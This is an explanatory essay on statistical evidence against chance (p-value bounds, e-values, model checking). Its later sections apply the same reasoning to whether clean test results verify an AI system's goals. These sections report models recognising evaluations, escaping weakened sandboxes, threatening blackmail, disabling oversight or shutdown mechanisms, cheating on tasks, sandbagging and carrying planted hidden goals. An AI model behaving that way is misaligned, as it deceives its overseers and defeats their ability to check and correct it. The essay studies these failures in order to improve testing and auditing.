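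The evidence is weak because effective drugs don't often produce p-values near 0.05 either. Chance gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 in 1% of trials. An effective drug does so in at most 3.7% of trials, or 3.7 times as often as chance, when its effect is about two standard deviations. A drug with an effect of four standard deviations usually gives a much lower p-value, so a result near 0.05 is evidence against an effect that large. The limit is 3.7 rather than 6.8 because a p-value doesn't show the direction of the deviation.

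The strength of the evidence also depends on whether we know the p-value itself or only that it was below 0.05. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, propose that researchers report the odds of correctly to incorrectly rejecting chance. If a test detects 80% of real effects and has a 5% false alarm rate, a significant result favors an effect by 16 to 1. But someone who learns that the p-value was 0.049 can no longer use the 16 to 1 ratio, because much of the 80% comes from trials with far lower p-values.

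Sellke and colleagues also give a limit that depends on the p-value alone. We can derive it by treating the p-value as the data. Under chance, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. Under an alternative, low values should be more common. A simple family of alternatives has the density:

k × p^(k − 1), with k between 0 and 1

When k is 1, this is the same as chance, and as k falls, more of the probability lies near zero. The density is also the likelihood ratio, since the density under chance is 1. It is highest when k = −1/ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. Substituting this value gives the limit for any p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37:

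−1 / (e × p × ln p)

The limit holds for a larger class of alternatives than this family. Under chance, 10% of the results with a p-value below any given level are also below a tenth of that level. The limit requires that under the alternative this share never shrinks as the level gets lower, and that the same is true for any fraction, not just a tenth.

The table compares this limit with exp(z²/2). The last column uses the p-value limit to give the lowest possible posterior probability that the result was due to chance, assuming a prior of 50%.

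| p-value | z | Limit for the best average | Limit from the p-value | Lowest probability of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 2.58 | 28 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 2.81 | 51 | 14 | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 3.29 | 224 | 53 | 1.8% |

The p-value limit is lower because its class of alternatives is narrower. It leaves out the alternative that made 3.7 to 1 possible, a drug whose effect is known to be exactly two standard deviations. Whether to leave out such alternatives is a matter of judgment. Sellke and colleagues point out that the limit is close to the one for symmetrical priors that peak at zero effect, and that many people think this class includes all the sensible priors. In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) had already compared limits for several wide classes of priors and found that even the priors least favorable to chance leave it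 much more probable than the p-value suggests.

Sellke and colleagues admit that their limit is biased against chance, since it assumes the best possible alternative in the class. When researchers can specify an alternative, they should calculate its likelihood instead. But Sellke and colleagues still recommend the limit for testing whether chance fits the data when there is no explicit alternative. In that case, a coincidence with a p-value of 0.05 can lower a 50% probability of chance only as far as 29%.

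### Bets against chance

Another way to measure evidence against chance is to bet against it. Before seeing the data, a gambler must choose a bet that costs a dollar and specifies a payoff for every possible result. No payoff can be negative, and if chance is the right explanation, the average payoff can't be more than a dollar. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald call the payoff an e-value and argue that a large one is evidence against chance (*E-values as statistical evidence*, 2026).

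For example, the gambler might bet that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the dollar by the likelihood ratio 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the coin is fair, these multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the dollar has become $7.49.

A result called Markov's inequality limits how often a gambler can win a lot if chance is right. Let r be the probability, under chance, that the payoff is at least 1/a. Those results alone contribute at least r × (1/a) to the average payoff, and the others can't reduce it because no payoff is negative. So:

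r × (1/a) ≤ average payoff ≤ 1, and therefore r ≤ a

A payoff of $20 or more therefore has a probability of at most 5% under chance. The proof doesn't use an alternative, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that an e-value's validity doesn't depend on the alternative.

This guarantee would fail if the gambler could choose the bet after seeing the tosses, because a bet on the exact sequence that came up would always win.

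The gambler can still use earlier tosses to decide how to bet on the next one. By a stronger version of Markov's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 1/a, however long the game continues, is at most a. The gambler can therefore stop at any point, which ordinary p-values don't allow. In one of Chugg and colleagues' examples, researchers test a treatment on 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1, and their boss pays for 30 more. An ordinary p-value for all 80 patients is then invalid, because whether the second group took part depended on the results of the first. With e-values, the researchers can multiply the payoffs from the two groups. This is useful for coincidences, since people often keep watching until something striking happens.

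### The cost of a bad bet

A gambler who chooses badly may win little even though chance is the wrong explanation. With the same 60 heads, a bet on 51% heads would be too cautious and pay only $1.46. A bet on 75% heads would be too bold and pay three cents, while a bet on 40% heads would be in the wrong direction and pay about a fifth of a cent. Someone who can't predict the direction could put half the dollar on 60% heads and half on 60% tails. That would pay $3.75, about half as much as the best bet.

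*ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) notes that even among strategies that should make money, some can be expected to earn much more than others. A small payoff may therefore only mean that the gambler chose a poor strategy. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme example of a bet that returns exactly one dollar whatever happens. This bet satisfies the rules but could never provide evidence against chance, so its failure to make money doesn't support chance either.

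For a normal average, even a gambler who picks the best single alternative can't be paid $20 unless z is at least 2.45, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014. Researchers who would have called a p-value of 0.05 significant will therefore need stronger data, but their guarantee will still hold if they decide to collect more.

### An alternative that nobody believes

Every bet against chance implies an alternative. Multiplying each result's probability under chance by its payoff gives a new set of probabilities, and each payoff is the likelihood ratio of the new probability to the old one. (If the average payoff under chance is below a dollar, the new probabilities add up to less than 1, and the gambler could have made a better bet.) *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) makes the same point about e-values. When chance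 is a single exact hypothesis, every optimal e-value is a likelihood ratio between some alternative and chance, whether or not anyone has stated that alternative.

But the gambler doesn't have to believe in that alternative. Chugg and colleagues give an example, taken from work by Ryabko and Monarev, that tests whether a string of bits is as random as a series of fair coin tosses by compressing it with a program such as zip. If zip makes the string n bits shorter, the e-value is 2^n, so saving 20 bits gives a payoff of more than a million. Random strings rarely compress because there aren't enough short codes for them all. Ryabko and Monarev found that standard random number generators produce strings that compress substantially, which is strong evidence that the bits aren't random.

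The implied alternative is a distribution in which the strings that zip compresses best are the most probable. Nobody thinks this distribution produced the bits, and the millions to one in its favor are no reason to believe it did. It only helps to detect that the bits have some structure.

### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that researchers can reject a model before they have an alternative. Researchers fit the model to the data, use it to simulate many new data sets, and check whether the real data look like the simulated ones. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to use graphs for this check, but researchers can also calculate a p-value. If the real data differ in some important way from nearly all the simulations, something is wrong with the model.

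One of their examples is a study of the effects of redrawing electoral districts in American states. The researchers measured how far each state legislature favored one party before and after an election, and began with the usual assumption that redistricting shifts this bias by a constant amount. On a graph, the lines for states with and without redistricting should then have been parallel. They weren't, because earlier bias predicted later bias much better in states that hadn't redrawn their districts. The researchers then fitted a model that allowed different slopes and found that the main effect of redistricting was to reduce bias towards either party, which the first model could not have revealed.

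At the start of the twentieth century, Newtonian physics had so many difficulties that physicists could tell something was wrong with it before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics can't both be exactly right, because the two are incompatible, but they have no accepted replacement. Gelman and Shalizi think that adding "none of the above" to the list of models wouldn't help, even if someone could calculate its likelihood.

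Many Bayesians object that rejecting a model always presupposes alternatives. Schiffels points out that if chance is the only hypothesis considered, its posterior probability is 100% whatever the data. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who says that pure significance tests have no role in the Bayesian framework. On this view, we should add any other models we take seriously to the list and calculate their posteriors, and if there are none, we have nothing to reject the model in favor of. Gelman and Shalizi call this "deeply unhelpful advice", because nobody can list every model that might be right.

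The objection is stronger when we ask what makes data look unlike the simulations. Suppose that twenty tosses give ten heads followed by ten tails. Ten is the most likely number of heads for a fair coin, so counting heads gives no evidence against chance. But the sequence has only two unbroken runs of heads or tails, and a fair coin gives two or fewer in about one of every 26,000 sets of twenty tosses. Since the sequence is as improbable as any other, to prefer counting runs we must already suspect that something could make successive tosses tend to match.

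Gelman and Shalizi can accept much of this. They advise researchers to think of particular errors that would spoil their conclusions and choose tests sensitive to them. That requires some idea of how the model might fail, but not an alternative with its own prior and likelihoods. The Bayesian objection therefore seems right about why a test is informative, but wrong if it means that researchers must formulate a rival before they can find out that their model doesn't fit. Passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the relevant way.

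### Rejecting chance and accepting an explanation

Suppose that a trial of a new drug has a p-value of 0.001. Before the trial, there was an 80% probability that any difference between the groups would be due to chance, a 15% probability that the drug works, and a 5% probability that the doctors could tell who was taking the drug and would rate those patients as healthier. Suppose also that the result is 53 times as likely under either an effective drug or biased ratings as under chance, which is the highest ratio that the p-value limit allows.

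The probability of chance falls from 80% to 7%. The probability that the drug works rises to 70%, and the probability that the ratings were biased rises to 23%, so the drug is still only three times as probable as the bias, as it was before the trial. Even a much larger trial with the same flaw could not raise the drug's probability above 75%. Neither the p-value nor the payoff of a bet would show this, because both would be the same whether the drug worked or the doctors were biased.

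A bet can favor a particular explanation over chance if someone seriously proposes that explanation and it gives exact probabilities to the data. The $7.49 from the 60 heads favors a coin with a 60% bias over a fair coin, but not over a fair coin thrown by someone skilled enough to make it land heads 60% of the time. To find out whether the coin or the thrower is responsible, we would need someone else to throw the coin.

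## Good behaviour as evidence of an AI system's goals

Developers test an AI system many times before releasing it. If it behaves well every time, they may reason that this would be a remarkable coincidence unless the system had the goals they intended, and conclude that the tests have verified its goals.

Like the argument for Mrs Stewart's telepathy, this one covers only one alternative, in this case a system that misbehaves at random. But other kinds of system would produce the same record of good behaviour.

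Developers tend not to claim that tests have verified a model's goals. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. ("Aligned" means roughly that a system acts as its developers intend.) But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from that September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

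### Other systems that would pass

An AI system can learn a goal that leads to the same actions as the intended one in every situation the developers set up, but to different actions elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) discusses language models that tailor their answers to what the user seems to believe. When the user is right, a model that aims to agree gives the same answers as one that aims to tell the truth. Testers can tell the two apart by asking questions on which the user is wrong, but only if they have thought of agreement as a possible goal.

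Even a well-chosen question can fail as a test of an AI system's goals if the system's behaviour depends on signs of a test, such as the format of the prompt. This dependence is called evaluation awareness, though the system need not understand the signs or intend to deceive anyone.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the safe bridge. After release, they are there only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Under release conditions, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

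An agent with no hidden aim that had merely learned to rely on the guardrails would also do well in the tests and fail without the guardrails. Santos-Grueiro calls this fragility and distinguishes it from strategic dependence, in which the system uses the signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different settings. The tests don't show which of the two a system has.

### Two hundred clean tests

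Suppose a developer's prior is 0.90 that a model has the intended goals, 0.08 that it is faulty and fails 5% of tests, and 0.02 that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Assume for now that a model with the intended goals never fails and that every test is recognisable.

| Clean tests | Intended goals | Fails 5% of tests | Recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
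| 50 | 97.2% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| 200 | 97.8% | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 97.8% | almost 0 | 2.2% |

A faulty model has only one chance in 28,500 of passing all 200 tests, so a clean record practically rules out that explanation. The record is no evidence against the possibility that the model recognises tests. The odds of intended goals against that possibility start at 0.90 to 0.02, or 45 to 1, and stay there however many tests the model passes, which is the same limit that kept telepathy improbable.

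The record favours intended goals over unintended ones by only 5 to 1, not the 28,500 to 1 that the developer may be tempted to quote, because a fifth of the probability of unintended goals belongs to the model that recognises tests. The first 50 tests account for most of the gain. Whether the remaining 2.2% risk is acceptable depends on how much damage the system could do.

A model with the intended goals may also make honest mistakes. If it fails one test in a thousand and the test-recognising model never fails, 2,000 clean tests reduce the odds from 45 to 1 to about 6 to 1, because the record is suspiciously good, like the unanimous witnesses' testimony. But the test-recognising model presumably makes honest mistakes too. If both models make them at the same rate, the odds remain 45 to 1.

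### Tests that the model doesn't recognise

The developer can get stronger evidence from tests that look like ordinary use. Suppose the third model behaves well in only 70% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its chance of passing ten of them is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8%, so ten passes raise the odds of intended goals about 35-fold, to roughly 1,600 to 1.

This depends on the model really not recognising the tests. Let s be the probability that some cue the developer has overlooked gives all ten away. The chance that the third model passes them is then:

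s + (1 − s) × 0.7^10

If s is 0.1, the ten results raise the odds only eightfold, and if s is 0.5, they don't quite double them. However many tests share the cue, together they can't raise the odds by more than a factor of 1/s. The overlooked cue is an error the tests share, so the remedy is to vary them, for example by having different people build them from different materials.

The result also depends on the 70% figure. A model might misbehave only when it finds a rare opportunity, say in one out of every thousand tests it doesn't recognise as tests. Ten clean tests would then raise the odds by only about 1%, and a 35-fold increase would take about 3,600. To make such a model improbable, testers need to create the rare opportunity on purpose, but the model may recognise the test if the opportunity looks too good.

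### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro has formalised the problem as a theorem. An interaction history is a sequence of inputs from an evaluator and responses from a system. A hypothesis about the system's alignment fixes the probability of each response, given the history so far and any information the system has that correlates with the evaluation (z). Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under an evaluation if they assign the same probability to every set of data the evaluation could produce. A hypothesis is verifiable under that evaluation only if no other hypothesis is equivalent to it.

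The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluators observe behaviour only on a finite set of histories.
- The hypotheses include some on which the system's responses depend on z.
- At least two hypotheses agree on every history in the evaluation and differ on histories outside it.

No test of behaviour within the evaluation can therefore distinguish those two hypotheses. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of a history as the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the system's responses, averaged over z. The evaluator's procedure determines the inputs in the same way under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption the responses also have the same probabilities. Every possible result is thus equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

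Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that different hypotheses give the same probabilities to everything that can be observed. The proof is short because it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Even without evaluation awareness, hypotheses that disagree about untested situations could all fit the results of finitely many tests, just as infinitely many curves fit three measurements of a gas. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption more worrying, because a system can then behave differently in a real situation that otherwise looks just like a test.

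The theorem concerns whether the evidence can single out one hypothesis, and it doesn't imply that the hypotheses are equally probable. In the example, no recognisable test can distinguish intended goals from the test-recognising model, yet intended goals remain 45 times as probable. A defender of the original argument can therefore appeal to the priors, for instance by arguing that training favours simple goals and that a goal of behaving differently in tests is complicated.

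Santos-Grueiro replies by demonstrating that ordinary training methods can produce a small language model whose behaviour depends on whether its instructions mention an evaluation. But the 0.02 in the example stands for how often this happens by accident, and a model deliberately trained to behave this way is little evidence of that frequency.

The theorem would not apply to a system too simple to respond to its context. Santos-Grueiro also denies that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception. Tests can find failures and show how a system behaves within the range they cover, but it is a mistake to extend the results to all situations.

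### A limit that needs no list of rivals

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Suppose that an interaction is equally likely to be a test or real. Let I be the mutual information between the cues available to the system and which of the two it is. I is 0 if the cues reveal nothing and about 0.69 if they reveal everything (in the units called nats). Let V be the largest difference, between tests and real use, in the probability of any kind of behaviour. Then:

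V ≤ √(2 × I)

If I is 0.005, no behaviour can be more than ten percentage points more common in real use than in tests, because a system can respond to the difference between tests and real use only through the cues. This limit holds whatever the system's goals are, including goals nobody has thought of, so it avoids the problem of the catch-all.

Using the limit is harder. Testers would have to know how much a perfect observer could learn from the cues, but an experiment measures only how much a particular model did learn. Ten percentage points is also a large gap, since a behaviour that never appeared in tests could appear in one real case out of ten. Rare cues can also matter a great deal. Suppose that 99% of real tasks look exactly like tests and 1% are unmistakably real. Even a perfect observer could then tell tests from real tasks only 50.5% of the time, but a system could behave perfectly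 in every test and misbehave in that 1%.

### Whether there is a goal to verify

The argument from clean tests also assumes that there is a fact about what a system's goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They start from a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict the decision well by supposing that it optimises for that outcome. For example, a mouse that keeps moving through a maze towards cheese is more strongly directed towards the cheese than one that wanders at random.

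Rajcic and Søgaard object that many goals fit the same behaviour. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding another condition makes each description more specific, and there is no general way to decide where to stop. They also argue that the definition by MacDermott and colleagues fails in odd cases. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for it.

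Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard attribute this to networks being able to implement the same goal in too many ways, but concede that their choice of classifier may have contributed. A failure with raw weights also doesn't show that other internal measurements would fail.

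They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well an observer's model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. This seems right when two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, and the choice between them then has no practical importance. But the hypotheses in the example predict different behaviour after release. The developer can ask, without mentioning goals, whether the model will behave as well in use as it did in the tests. Rephrasing the question this way doesn't change the rival hypotheses or their odds.

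Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goals may be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch agents interact in realistic simulations, though they mention the objection that a simulation may soon be out of date because the way people use AI keeps changing. A system may also recognise a simulation as a test.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways, which *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls prompted and unprompted. In the prompted version, researchers ask a model to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. In the unprompted version, they count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers without being asked. The prompted version shows what a model can recognise, while the unprompted version can miss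 recognition that the model doesn't put into words.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) used the prompted method with twelve language models as judges. Each judge's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and frontier models also scored well above chance. A judge with a score of 0.8 must have some threshold at which it flags tests at least 37 percentage points more often than real use. A model that acted on such cues could therefore behave very differently in tests than in real use.

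When a realistic task also contained explicit signs of grading, the judges differed. GPT-5.4 more often based its judgment on the task, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more weight to the signs. A developer who uses only one model to check a test's realism may therefore miss a cue that another model would detect.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of its ability to find information on the web, and then decrypted the answers. The rival explanation in the example requires both that the model recognises the test and that it behaves better because of this.

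The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model contained. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

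The improvement is weaker evidence of better goals than it seems, because a model that respects its limits and a model that has become better at noticing tests would each have a low rate of escapes. Both versions of the new model voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for awareness that the model didn't express. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema, reports figures from an investigator who examined the model's internal activity during an automated audit. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

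The other 57% cannot be counted as unrecognised tests, because a low score can also mean that the readings showed awareness without connecting it to a choice, or that they missed the awareness. If a hundred transcripts did include 57 unrecognised tests, all clean, the third model in the example would have had only about one chance in 700 million of passing them. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The developer in the example needs that estimate to replace the invented 70%.

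A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) tried to measure the effect. The blogger peralice gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%.

The newer model therefore behaved well in 66% of the runs without the line, which happens to be close to the 70% in the example. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and tried only one change to the prompt because such tests are expensive. That change was the most "telling" one from an earlier post. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, in which case it would cheat even more often when it suspects nothing. We can't infer the model's goals from cheating on one task, but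 the cheating shows that a clean record on labelled tests can be misleading.

### Changing what the model recognises

Researchers can also change a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how it behaves. If the model has the intended goals, removing that awareness should make little difference. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo, a group that tests AI systems for deception. Covert behaviour became more common when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less common when they introduced reasoning about an evaluation.

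Anthropic did something similar in July 2026 with a model's internal activity. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* describes a test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened blackmail, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The researchers found that concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in Sonnet 4.5. When they switched off the patterns for these concepts, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

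Anthropic concludes that knowing about the evaluation may have partly caused the model's good behaviour. That caution seems right, because switching off patterns could also disturb the model in other ways. A useful control would be to switch off equally strong patterns unrelated to tests. If the model still never threatened blackmail, disturbance alone would be a poor explanation for the change in behaviour.

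Such an experiment can also support intended goals. If a model kept behaving well after researchers tried to remove its awareness of being tested, the result would count like good behaviour in a test it didn't recognise, with s now the probability that the removal failed. Without such evidence, some evaluators prefer to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model voiced awareness of being evaluated so often that the evaluator considered the tests unreliable.

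Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about a model's internal workings can separate hypotheses that the theorem leaves unresolved. Two models may give the same answers but compute them differently. For example, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that, in the same Anthropic research, concepts such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were active even during ordinary requests in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code.

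To turn such a reading into a likelihood ratio, we need to know how often it appears in models with a hidden goal and how often in models without one. Nobody can sort ordinary models into these two groups in advance, but researchers can create a model with a hidden goal.

### Audits of models with planted goals

In an audit of this kind, researchers plant a goal or behaviour in a model, and auditors try to discover it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count the auditors' successes and failures. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* in 2025. The later *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) covers models that deliberately underperform, and *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

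Suppose auditors find 90% of planted goals and report a hidden goal in 5% of the models that have none. They then examine the developer's model and find nothing. The probability of that result is 0.95 if the model has the intended goals and 0.10 if it has a hidden goal that is as easy to find as a planted one. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, so the odds against the test-recognising model rise from 45:1 to about 430:1.

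The number of planted goals limits how precisely we can estimate the 90% detection rate. Suppose auditors had found all 20 planted goals. If every detection rate was equally probable beforehand, they would still have a 1 in 22 chance of missing the next one, so an audit that finds nothing would have a ratio of about 21 to 1. Planting more goals would improve the estimate of the detection rate, but only for goals of the same kind.

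A goal that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find than one that researchers plant. Researchers can plant a goal by finetuning, which is additional training of a finished model. *AuditBench* cites a 2025 paper by Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*. If auditors succeed by detecting such traces, their success is little evidence that they could find a goal that developed gradually with everything else the model learned. But planted goals could be harder to find than natural ones if researchers have trained the model to conceal them.

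Let u be the probability that the auditors' methods are blind to unplanted goals, so that they would report one no more often than in a model without any. With the figures above, the probability of finding nothing when there is a hidden goal becomes:

u × 0.95 + (1 − u) × 0.10

If u is 0.3, the likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to about 2.7. Even if the auditors never missed a planted goal, the ratio could not exceed 1/u, or about 3.3. Their success rate on planted goals therefore gives a likelihood ratio for planted goals, but the ratio for unplanted goals also depends on u, and more successes on planted goals do little to reduce u.

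Auditors who know that a model has a planted goal can keep searching until they find it, while someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A similar problem arose when DNA analysts knew they were taking a proficiency test. Researchers can reduce the problem in audits by including models without planted goals and not telling the auditors which ones they are. They can also use these models to measure the rate of false alarms.

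Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives this sort of evidence a limited role. It rates unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely", based on four arguments. Anthropic's experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and its review of the training it actually used each make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each make it "unlikely".

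Combining the four arguments is reasonable to the extent that they could not all fail for the same reason. If the evidence about earlier models also came mainly from tests, evaluation awareness could weaken two of the arguments at once. The report's limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic now bases some tests on real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, and intends to keep using parallel lines of argument.

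Auditors could estimate u more directly from problems that arose without being planted. Developers sometimes discover an unwanted behaviour through users' complaints or by monitoring real use. They could then give the model to auditors who haven't heard about the problem and see whether the auditors find it. Auditors would learn more about u from twenty such cases than from another thousand planted goals, although the cases would include only problems that somebody had noticed.

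## Harmful behaviour as evidence of an AI system's intentions

When a model does something harmful on its own initiative, its developers want to know what the action shows about its goals. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the software that monitors it. This looks like scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that the developers didn't intend, but the agent may have deleted the software only because it was slowing a program down.

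A single harmful act refutes the claim that the agent never does anything harmful, whatever the reason for the act. It is much weaker evidence that the agent is scheming. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent is scheming, a 10% chance that it is easily confused, and an 89% chance that it is neither. Over a month of work, a scheming agent has a 50% chance of deleting the software, an easily confused one has a 20% chance, and one that is neither has a one in 10,000 chance. After the deletion, the probability of scheming is about 20% and the probability of confusion is about 80%.

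The deletion favours scheming over a sound agent by 5,000 to 1, but over no scheming by only about 25 to 1, because confused agents also delete things. Whether the agent was scheming or confused affects which remedy would work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, points out that a filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model. A model that meant to escape oversight would find a way round the filter.

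### Signing apes and scheming models

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government.

Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Admirers thought she had combined two words to describe something new, but she would have made the same two signs if she had noticed the water and then the bird.

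The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, but when he reviewed recordings of every interaction between Nim and his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. The trainer of a horse called Clever Hans had similarly signalled, without knowing it, when to stop tapping out the answer to a sum. In his longest "sentence", Nim used sixteen signs to ask repeatedly for an orange, with no grammar. An animal that had only learned to keep signing until it got a treat would do the same. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

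Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure partly on hype and researchers' attachment to their animals. They put more weight on the lack of a null hypothesis, by which they mean a statement of what more ordinary explanations would predict. Without one, researchers collected impressive anecdotes and judged success by whether the animals' behaviour looked like language.

They see similar problems in studies of scheming. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave models a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told them to achieve it at all costs because nothing else mattered. When the models then found out that their developers wanted something different, some disabled an oversight mechanism to continue pursuing the original goal. A scheming model might do this, but so might a model that takes "at all costs" literally. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers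 need a control condition, such as the same scenario without the emphatic instruction.

Summerfield and colleagues also ask for clearer theories and less language that attributes thoughts and desires to models without good reason. They don't deny that scheming is possible. Developers may reward the wrong thing in training, models learn from texts with many examples of human deceit, and agents already set themselves intermediate goals. These are reasons to give scheming a substantial prior probability, but they don't show that a particular experiment has found it.

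Researchers who study language models have an advantage over those who studied apes like Nim, because they can often easily put a model back in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail.

### The cost of waiting

A company may need to act before it knows why its agent deleted the software, because delay could do serious damage if the model is knowingly causing harm. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* stresses the importance of recognising such a model as early as possible.

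How much evidence the company needs depends on what it is thinking of doing. Suppose that extra monitoring would cost £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million if the agent is scheming. The monitoring is worth buying if the probability of scheming is above 2%, so 20% is more than enough. If withdrawing the agent would prevent the same loss but cost £30 million, the company should withdraw it only if the probability is above 60%. The essay makes the related point that companies could respond to evidence of scheming in many ways short of withdrawal, such as accepting a less useful model or giving the safety team more staff. This is its reply to people who doubt that such evidence would change anything because companies wouldn't withdraw their models.

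This is compatible with the demand for controls, since a company can monitor its model without announcing that the model is a schemer. Announcing it too readily also does harm because, as the essay warns, a pattern of sensational claims makes people less likely to believe a true one later.

### Model forensics

Investigating why a model did something harmful is called model forensics or, in some of the same work, model incrimination. The essay distinguishes misalignment, in which the system knowingly violated the user's intent, from a mistake, in which it caused harm without realising.

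It lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour seems to have had a more innocent explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, made up web search results when researchers had planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model had treated the material as an attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts. In another case, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, but they stopped doing so when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths.

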